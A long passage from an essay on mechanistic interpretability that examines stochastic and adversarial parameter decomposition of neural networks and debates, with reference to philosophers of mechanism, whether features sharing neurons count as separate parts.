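Braun and colleagues chose the k components by using gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output, which is often a poor approximation. Their method also requires setting k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network.

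### Random removals

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads the layer's input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. There can be more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent more mechanisms than the layer has dimensions. Pieces that are always needed together can later be grouped into a larger component.

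A small trained function predicts how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the piece stays in full. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the piece may disappear, stay or do anything in between. Training minimizes

‖W − Σuvᵀ‖² + β₁·D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) + β₂·Σgᵖ

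where W′ is the sum of the masked pieces and the β's set the balance between the terms. (The full version adds a term that masks one layer at a time.) The second term requires the output to survive the random removals. Without the third, the method could call every piece important and never remove anything.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks for which they knew, or thought they knew, the right answer. In networks that stored 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10, the pieces pointed in almost exactly the true directions, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true lengths. The attribution-based method had made them about 10% too short. The researchers allowed 20 pieces for the 5 features, and only 5 ended up with any appreciable size.

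In another test, they inserted a matrix that copies the two-dimensional state. The method found two pieces, although five features pass through them. A transcoder could divide this step into more and more specialized latents, much as a larger dictionary can replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square". Pieces of the weights are more constrained because they have to add up to the original matrix.

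Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the disputed network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Its input weights split into 100 pieces, one for each input and each connected to several neurons. Its output weights split into 50 pieces, but nearly all of them were needed for any input, so they amount to one undivided block. Braun and colleagues had split these output weights into 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen k. The stochastic method also split the block incorrectly when the penalty on importance was too strong, but the masked network then reproduced the original output poorly, so the error could be detected. Results were similar when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, though those results depended on the random seed.

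These tests show that the method can recover known wiring, but recovering operations is harder. In the network with eleven neurons and 55 ANDs, for example, we can split the input weights into eleven columns, one for each input. We can then remove any combination of the columns for inactive inputs without changing anything, because the network multiplies them by zero. The split is perfect by this standard, yet no single column computes an AND, which requires two columns contributing to the same neuron. Any network whose inputs arrive separately and are mostly zero can be split this way, however much its operations share neurons.

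### Why every combination matters

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded pieces together and check that the output stays the same. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass the weaker test as unneeded. But removing only one shifts the output by 5, so each matters when the other is present.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Someone could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, each producing the right output on its own text, then add one more component so that they all sum to the network's weights. With only the right component switched on for each text, this scheme would reproduce every output perfectly, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. It fails when some of the other components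 are left on, because they interfere.

The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the network's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Without this property, an account of a hundred prompts might be a hundred unrelated explanations.

The any-combination test is useful for the question of parts because it checks independence directly. If the needed pieces do the same work whatever happens to all the others, their contribution doesn't depend on the others on that input. This is close to Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system. The test also handles backups better than ordinary ablation does. If someone has two healthy kidneys, removing either one alone might suggest that neither matters. With the any-combination test, at least one has to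 count as needed because the combinations include removing both, though the method may choose between them arbitrarily.

### Worst-case removals in a language model

Random masks rarely include the most damaging combination. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the masks that change the output most. It can alter only the parts of pieces that the importance scores mark as unneeded. The full objective is

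β₁·max D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) + β₂·mean D(f(x; W), f(x; W′)) + β₃·Σgᵖ + β₄·Σs·log₂(1 + s) + β₅·‖Δ‖²

The first term uses the worst masks the search can find, and the second uses random ones. The third penalizes importance, as before. In the fourth, s is the sum of a piece's importance scores over a batch of text, each raised to the power p. This term discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. For example, the penalty is about 666 for one piece that is fully needed 100 times, but about 567 in total for two pieces that are each fully needed 50 times. The last term keeps Δ small, where Δ is the part of the weights the pieces don't cover.

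Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use. The table shows how well the model predicted text after different removals.

| What the model uses | Prediction loss |
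|---|---|
| Its original weights | 2.71 |
| All the pieces | 2.72 |
| The needed pieces, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 |
| The needed pieces alone | 2.94 |

With only the needed pieces, the model has the same loss that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. On the scale that Shi and colleagues use for claims about features, this is partial evidence of functional substitution. The result is impressive for 2% of the pieces, but much of the original model's performance is missing.

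The worst-case results are much less favourable. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the divergence between the altered and original models' predictions was 0.83. At that divergence, the altered model gave the tokens the original predicted a bit less than half their former probability, on a geometric average. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces makes the model worse than random guessing.

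Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it would be too strict to require passing the test completely. If many circuits share the same neurons, each inactive one adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each shift an output by 0.01, up or down at random. The total shift would typically be about 0.3. A search that removed every downward shift and kept the upward ones would produce a shift of about 5. The researchers would still like to call these circuits unneeded, but they concede that the circuits are somewhat involved in the computation.

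This is a reasonable defence, and a reason to treat separability as a matter of degree. But it may not explain the whole failure. The search had to use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch so that it couldn't exploit accidental noise in one text. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that much better robustness is achievable. For now, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from a flawed decomposition and how much from real dependence between the model's operations.

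### What individual pieces do

Because the model was trained on masked pieces, good scores under masking are less surprising, so experiments outside the training objective are useful. In one, researchers studied how the model attends to recent words, a behaviour usually assigned to a single attention head. The decomposition instead pointed to a pair of pieces that span several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

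In another experiment, the model had to close the bracket in "< u , v" and gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing either of two pieces lowered this to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046, with other closing symbols becoming more likely. The two pieces seem to contribute specifically to choosing the right bracket. A circuit of 14 pieces could predict the bracket by itself, but it failed completely when a search chose which other pieces to leave in. A circuit selected to withstand such a search had 162 pieces, though it was for a different prediction, ">" directly after "u". Some circuit diagrams may be short partly because nobody has tested them this way.

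Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that is active at the start of emoticons. They changed its output direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces. Training a small set of added weights on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers also say they picked this example because it looked easy. Still, they predicted the edit's effect from what the piece reads and writes, which is a better test than finding a convincing label for it.

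The evidence on robustness is mixed. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times it, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above), whereas dictionaries of activations kept growing. But different seeds produced rather different pieces. A piece's closest match in another run had an average cosine of about 0.5 for both the reading and the writing directions, compared with 0.8 for transcoders trained in the usual way on single layers and 0.13 for untrained pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, it is harder to call any one piece a part that the method discovered.

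Another difficulty is that, for the language model, the function that determines which pieces are needed is another transformer that nobody has interpreted. It takes activations from all the layers as input and can use later words in the text as well as earlier ones. Based on the dimensions the researchers give, it has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The rule for when each piece matters therefore comes from this larger network, even though the pieces come from the model's own weights.

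### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

All three methods assume that a network's weights are the sum of the weights its mechanisms would have separately. Olah and colleagues, who once made the same assumption, now doubt that it generally holds. In their example, a network stores two features as opposite directions of a single number and has to double each one. Separately, each mechanism would need a weight of 2, so their sum would be 4. But a single weight of 2 doubles the number whichever feature is active, so the shared weight is more like the maximum of the two weights than their sum.

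One reply is that doubling is a single operation that both features use, so the weight is a single component. Olah and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that it is tempting here. It also fits the results from the toy networks, where the method split the copying matrix into two pieces shared by five features and left the output weights of the 50-neuron network as one block. A part can serve several purposes, and a method that identifies such a part as shared is working correctly.

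The reply is less convincing when mechanisms share only some of their weights. In the eleven-neuron network, four ANDs use the connection from input 1 to the first neuron, which has a weight of 1. If we gave each AND its own component with all the connections it needs, the four components' weights at that connection would add up to 4 instead of 1. Dividing the weight among them would leave each with a quarter of what it needs, so none would work alone. We can split the weights by input, as before, but we can't write them as a sum of 55 working ANDs. Olah and colleagues expect this kind of partial sharing whenever features overlap without being exact opposites.

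A defender of parameter decomposition could accept that its pieces are wires that lead into operations, and study how they combine at the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have started to do this. They point out that training should discourage unrelated circuits from interacting, because they would corrupt each other's results. They also estimated how often pairs of pieces make large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. The pattern looked simpler than the worst case, in which every piece interacts with every other, but they call this evidence far from definitive.

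Some of the pieces have specific effects that researchers can predict and change, so the decompositions are more than a convenient description. They are good evidence that much of a small language model's wiring is unused on any given input, and that researchers can remove most of this unused wiring in ordinary combinations with a moderate loss of performance. They are weaker evidence that the operations are separable, since two pieces can pass the removal test and still produce a result together that neither produces alone. To show separability, researchers would need to show that what a neuron does with one needed piece stays roughly the same when other needed pieces change. Current tests don't check this because they leave every needed piece in place.

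## Whether shared neurons make the operations integrated

Splitting a network's weights can show which pieces matter on a given input, but it doesn't show whether those pieces do separate work once they meet at the same neurons. Someone could argue that they don't, as follows:

1. A part of a mechanism needs an operation of its own.
2. In computation in superposition, the neurons that perform one operation also perform others.
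3. Each operation gives the right result only because most of the others are inactive.
4. If an operation works only while the others that use its neurons are inactive, nobody can assign it to a separate part.
5. The operations are therefore integrated, even if researchers can read each result separately.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, writing as a critic of mechanistic explanation, gives a strict version of the first premise. In a passage that *Getting over Atomism* quotes, he says that mechanisms seem to need parts with dedicated functions, and that a structure with several functions violates this requirement. Bechtel and Richardson require less, since localization in their sense only means claiming that something in the system performs each operation. Networks designed by Hänni and colleagues and by Adler and Shavit support the second and third premises, and a network trained by Ferreira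 da Silva and Heimersheim supports the second. The fourth premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction of what someone would have to add to infer integration from shared neurons.

Cammarata disputes how often the second premise holds in practice. The circuit that made superposition famous seemed to show an image model storing a car feature in dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. When he trained smaller versions of an improved model, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, and didn't combine unrelated ones. If he is right, the argument applies to fewer networks than the superposition picture suggested.

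Weiskopf's version of the first premise also seems too strict. In the network with eleven neurons and 55 ANDs, every neuron helps with ten ANDs, so none has a dedicated function. But each pair of neurons serves exactly one AND, so a pair can have its own function even though both of its neurons are shared. However, the ANDs interfere with each other when several are active at once, so the argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises.

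### A larger network inside the small one

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a network with superposition noisily simulates a larger, sparser network in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, someone who thinks superposed features are parts of the mechanism can assign the operations to the larger network. The 55 ANDs would belong to 55 simulated neurons, and the eleven real neurons would be the hardware. The ANDs would then be separate operations even though they share neurons, just as programs that share a processor are separate programs.

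The 50-neuron network provides some evidence for this. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's pattern of activity to another input's neurons, the second input's output was the strongest. Moving activity between two of a hundred simulated neurons should have the same effect.

An integrationist, someone who accepts the argument above, can answer that the simulated network leads to wrong predictions about the real one. The table compares the eleven-neuron network with a larger one that has a separate neuron for every AND.

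| Situation | 55 separate neurons | Eleven shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Three inputs are on | 3 ANDs read as true | 13 or 15 ANDs read as true |
| Someone deletes one neuron | 1 AND stops working | 10 ANDs stop working |

We have to go back to the real neurons to explain the extra answers or the wider damage. Readable results are also too weak a test for a simulated network. By that test, a wide layer with random weights would simulate a network with a neuron for every AND of its inputs, even though nothing uses those ANDs.

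The defender therefore needs interventions that have matching effects in both networks. Williams and colleagues point to causal abstraction, a framework that formalizes how high-level and low-level descriptions of one network can serve different explanatory goals. By this standard, the larger network, whose operations are separate, can describe well what the real one does on sparse inputs. But that description doesn't explain how shared neurons keep the operations separate, or when they will fail to.

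### Weak coupling on sparse inputs

Coupling comes in degrees, so the interference may be weak enough to ignore. Much of neuroscience, including the study of brain lesions, assumes that systems are nearly decomposable, according to the Brains blog essay *Emergence in the brain, Part I*. Ablation experiments on neural networks often make a similar assumption.

The made-up random network from earlier, with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, shows how strong the coupling can be. When both of an AND's inputs are on, together they add 1 to its readout. Each other active input adds 0.05, so the signal is twenty times as strong as the interference from any one of them. In one of Simon's physical examples, the forces that hold molecules together are only about ten times as strong as those that fold them.

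But the interference adds up as more inputs become active. The table gives the average error in the readout for one AND.

| Active inputs in total | Both of the AND's inputs on | One on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.035 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

With six active inputs, the error in the worst column reaches 1/4, which is no better than a weighted sum of the raw inputs could do. With 21 active inputs, the average readout for an AND that should be false is 1 when one of its inputs is on. The network is the same in every row, but its operations are nearly decomposable at the top of the table and strongly coupled at the bottom.

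Simon also allowed subsystems to depend on the aggregate behaviour of the others, and this fits the random network quite well. The average error depends on how many other inputs are on, and hardly on which ones. However many others are on, the readout is on average 0.95 higher when both of an AND's inputs are on than when only one is. A readout that also received the number of active inputs could therefore correct much of the interference by adjusting its threshold, though individual pairs would still vary around the average.

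The integrationist's best answer is that the inputs, not the network, keep the operations separate. Simon's rooms stay at different temperatures because their walls are insulated, whereas the ANDs don't interfere with each other because most inputs are off. On this view, operations that need most inputs to be off aren't separate, even if that is usually the case.

This is a fair description, but most mechanisms need suitable conditions. According to *Getting over Atomism*, even atomists, who want to specify a part's function with little reference to the rest of the system, accept that the part may need normal background conditions. They require only that changing those conditions doesn't change the part's function. The neurons in the eleven-neuron network meet this requirement. Each one always outputs the number of its active inputs minus 1, with a minimum of zero. When a third input comes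 on, the neuron's operation stays the same, but its output may no longer reliably indicate a particular AND.

So the fourth premise is too strong. An operation can depend on sparse inputs and still be separate enough to study alone, provided researchers specify how sparse the inputs must be. Whether this holds in a language model depends on how many features are active at once and how much each disturbs the others, and there are no good estimates of both for operations known to share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of weight removals that did the most damage. The damage they found suggests that small interactions can add up in language models too, although a flawed decomposition may explain some of it.

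### Sharing neurons and needing one another

Two operations can use the same neurons without depending on each other. The reactions in yeast depend on one another, but the ANDs in the random network only interfere with one another, since each becomes more accurate when the other inputs are switched off.

The neurons in these designed layers don't depend on one another either. They all receive the inputs in parallel, so silencing one doesn't change the others' outputs. Because such a layer has no feedback, it isn't integrated on Bechtel's 1997 account. It could still count as integrated on the broader 1993 definition, which depends on how far organization determines what the components do.

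Trained networks are better examples for the integrationist than designed ones. In the absolute-value network, the correcting neuron would only make the output worse without the neuron whose error it cancels. This is real dependence between components, though only in one direction.

The functions in the 50-neuron network depend on each other in a less obvious way. Each of the 100 functions has a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, probably because they all have to share the neurons. With only 50 functions, the network could give each its own neuron and a slope of 1. The other functions therefore help determine what each one does, even on an input where the others are all inactive. The code for a single input isn't enough to explain why the slope is 0.81.

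This probably counts as integration on the 1993 definition, but it is mild. The other functions affected the slope during training, but they don't have to be active for the finished network to compute this one. In *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, Bechtel uses the mitochondrion to show how independent units can become integrated. It probably descends from a free-living bacterium, but some of its DNA has moved to the host cell's nucleus, and it now depends on proteins that the host makes. The mitochondrion needs its host from moment to moment, whereas a function in the 50-neuron network doesn't need the other 99 to be active.

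Shared neurons are therefore weak evidence of integration. It would be stronger evidence if inhibiting one operation made another fail on an input where the two should be unrelated. Researchers would have to inhibit the first operation without silencing the shared neurons, since silencing them would damage both operations whether or not they depended on each other.

### Can an integrated system still have a mechanism?

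A defender of mechanisms could also accept that a network is integrated but deny that this prevents it from being explained mechanistically. Bechtel takes this position on the brain. Some critics he discusses hold that every component of the brain contributes to everything the brain does. He agrees that brain regions are much less independent than Simon's rooms, but thinks they still specialize.

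Bechtel explains this with small-world networks. These have dense clusters of local connections, which let regions specialize, and a few long connections, which let distant activity influence those regions. For example, when cells in the thalamus, deep in the brain, fire about 10 times a second, they relay information to and from the cortex. When they fire about 6 times a second, they instead draw cortical cells into the rhythms of early sleep. This changes how a visual area called MT processes motion, but MT still has a role in detecting motion. Bechtel also cites an experiment in which ongoing fluctuations in motor areas accounted for most of the variation in how hard people pressed a button.

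Bechtel calls his approach dynamic mechanistic explanation. Researchers first assign operations to brain regions as if the regions were nearly independent. They then find out how the rest of the brain changes each operation and describe these influences in equations. The first assignment is only an approximation, but later research builds on it.

An integrationist might answer that a neural network's weights already give exact equations for it, and researchers still don't understand it. Equations help when they refer to components that someone can identify. Bechtel's components come from clustering, which the small examples may lack. He notes that a fully connected network leaves "little opportunity for specialization". If we link any two of the eleven neurons that share an input, every neuron is linked to every other. The comparison is loose because these links represent shared inputs, not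 signals, but it suggests that there are no groups to start from. The Dallas circuit is more promising for Bechtel's approach because its neurons fall into groups with different effects.

Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, don't require such groups. On their account, every mechanism has organized parts, but it may have no level of organization between the smallest parts and the whole. They give regular networks of simple nodes as an example. The whole can still do things that its parts can't do alone, just as two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin. On this view, the eleven neurons are the parts, and the 55 ANDs are what they compute together.

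This seems right, so integration among features would not be a reason to stop looking for mechanisms. But the integrationist loses little by accepting it, because if the neurons are the only parts, the features are not parts, which is what the integrationist wanted to show. Researchers would also lose the shorter explanation they hoped to get from features. A mechanism with all of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons as its parts, and no intermediate level, would be very hard to understand.

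Shared neurons therefore don't establish integration by themselves. The argument is more convincing for a network in which many operations are active at once, or in which many neurons mainly correct others. Even there, it would count against treating features as parts, but not against treating neurons as parts.

### Explanations that name no parts

Silberstein and Chemero say, in a passage that *Getting over Atomism* quotes, that where localization and decomposition fail, the explanation comes from properties of the whole network and its dynamics. Mechanists might respond by broadening their account, but the follow-up to Silberstein and Chemero's paper argues that without localization and decomposition, it isn't clear what makes an explanation mechanistic.

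The 50-neuron network's overall performance can be explained this way, without mentioning any particular neuron. Its loss is low because the codes share the neurons evenly and overlap little. But to explain why the seventh output is high on a given input, we have to name the neurons in that input's code. The two explanations answer different questions, so the success of the first doesn't mean that decomposition has failed.

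*Getting over Atomism* describes a similar case in a study of memory. People drove around a virtual town, then answered questions about which shops were close together and which they had visited first. In measures of the whole brain network, the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, was a hub for both kinds of question. The researchers took this property of the whole network as a clue to the operation the region itself performs, and proposed that it coordinates a slow rhythm across other regions.

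Silberstein and Chemero's argument is therefore stronger for general results about superposition, such as how many neurons a task needs, than for the Dallas circuit, where suppressing an identified group of neurons changes the answer in a specific way. If the argument applies to that circuit at all, the reason is that the same neurons may do something else in other contexts.

### Parts whose functions change

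The philosopher Daniel Burnston, who wrote *Getting over Atomism*, thinks that a system can still be decomposed when its parts change function between contexts. He requires that researchers be able to specify what each part does within a given context, and that different parts differ in how their functions vary between contexts.

MT is his main example of a region with several functions. It is best known for motion, but 94% of its cells also respond to depth, so researchers can't simply divide it into a motion area and a depth area. He also describes an experiment by Canolty and colleagues, who recorded the same motor-cortex cells while monkeys reached for a target and while they controlled a cursor through an electrode. The cells contributed to both tasks, but their firing followed the brain's background rhythm in one repeatable way during reaching and in another during cursor control.

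The 50-neuron network meets Burnston's conditions easily when one input is active. Each neuron helps compute 10 to 12 of the 100 functions, and the set varies from neuron to neuron. The conditions are harder to apply when two active inputs share a neuron, because the neuron then contributes to both functions through a single number. If every combination of active inputs counts as a separate context, there are 4,950 contexts with two active inputs and about 3.9 million with four.

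A contextualist doesn't have to list everything a neuron does, because one rule covers most of it. The neuron contributes to the functions of whichever positive inputs have it in their codes. This rule becomes less accurate as more inputs become active, but it still gives a useful decomposition, which is a good reason to prefer Burnston's view to Weiskopf's strict requirement.

Burnston's *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* (2022) adds that a system remains open to mechanistic explanation if researchers can discover how it recognizes a context and reorganizes itself. Silberstein has objected that mechanists who accept this much context-sensitivity are only restating his own view. Burnston replies that the two views should lead to different research, because on his view, scientists should look for the mechanism behind each change of function. In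 the small networks, this mechanism is easy to find because the weights determine which neurons respond to each input.

Language models fit this view in some respects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how strongly the neuron adds its fixed vector. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. A contextualist would count the Tornado mode as another of the neuron's functions, while an atomist might regard it as an exception to the neuron's real function.

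One disadvantage of contextualism is that its descriptions are always open to revision, because a new context may reveal a new function. This matters for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists, as one of the original reasons for interpretability research, the hope of predicting problematic behaviour before anyone encounters it. A list of what each neuron does in familiar contexts would be much less useful for that purpose than an account of what determines its function in new ones.

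### More than one way to divide a network

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They disagree with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* of "carving neural networks at their joints". Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A larger dictionary that splits one latent into several may just provide a more detailed description.

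On this view, we needn't choose between the ten latents and the single curve as descriptions of the character count, since each may suit a different purpose. It may also be a mistake to ask whether a network is integrated without specifying how to divide it. The eleven-neuron network can be divided into neurons that each perform a fixed operation, but not into 55 ANDs that each have their own neurons.

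Pluralism doesn't make every decomposition acceptable or guarantee that a useful one exists at the level of features. If features give poor predictions when many are active, they fail the pluralists' own standard for those inputs. They may still be the best units for steering a model or detecting a topic.

### Are features all there is?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raises the possibility that researchers could settle the dispute about shared neurons and still misunderstand what a network does. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, but doubts that they represent everything this way, or that each direction has one meaning that people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

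Smith gives the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. It has a clear function in the program but may correspond to nothing in the input or output. A network could contain similar features, and researchers who label features by the text that activates them would probably misunderstand them. He also found features in small language models that, in one circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but seemed to have narrower meanings on the text that activated them most. This is close to Burnston's view that a part's function depends on its context.

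Smith also suggests, more radically, that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. He takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a long search found that it led to better positions. The program represents the choice, but it may have no internal state that represents the reason for it. Smith suggests that circuits may come first in a network, and that features may sometimes be a residue of the computation.

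Tacit representation doesn't require integration. A chess program's search can be a separate module with a well-defined operation, even if the program doesn't explicitly represent the reasons for a move. But tacit representation does mean that a complete list of features could leave out part of the mechanism, even if the features share few neurons. The line-breaking circuit is a modest example. Someone who looked only for features would find the character count and the line width, but miss the operation that compares them, which depends on the attention heads' weights.
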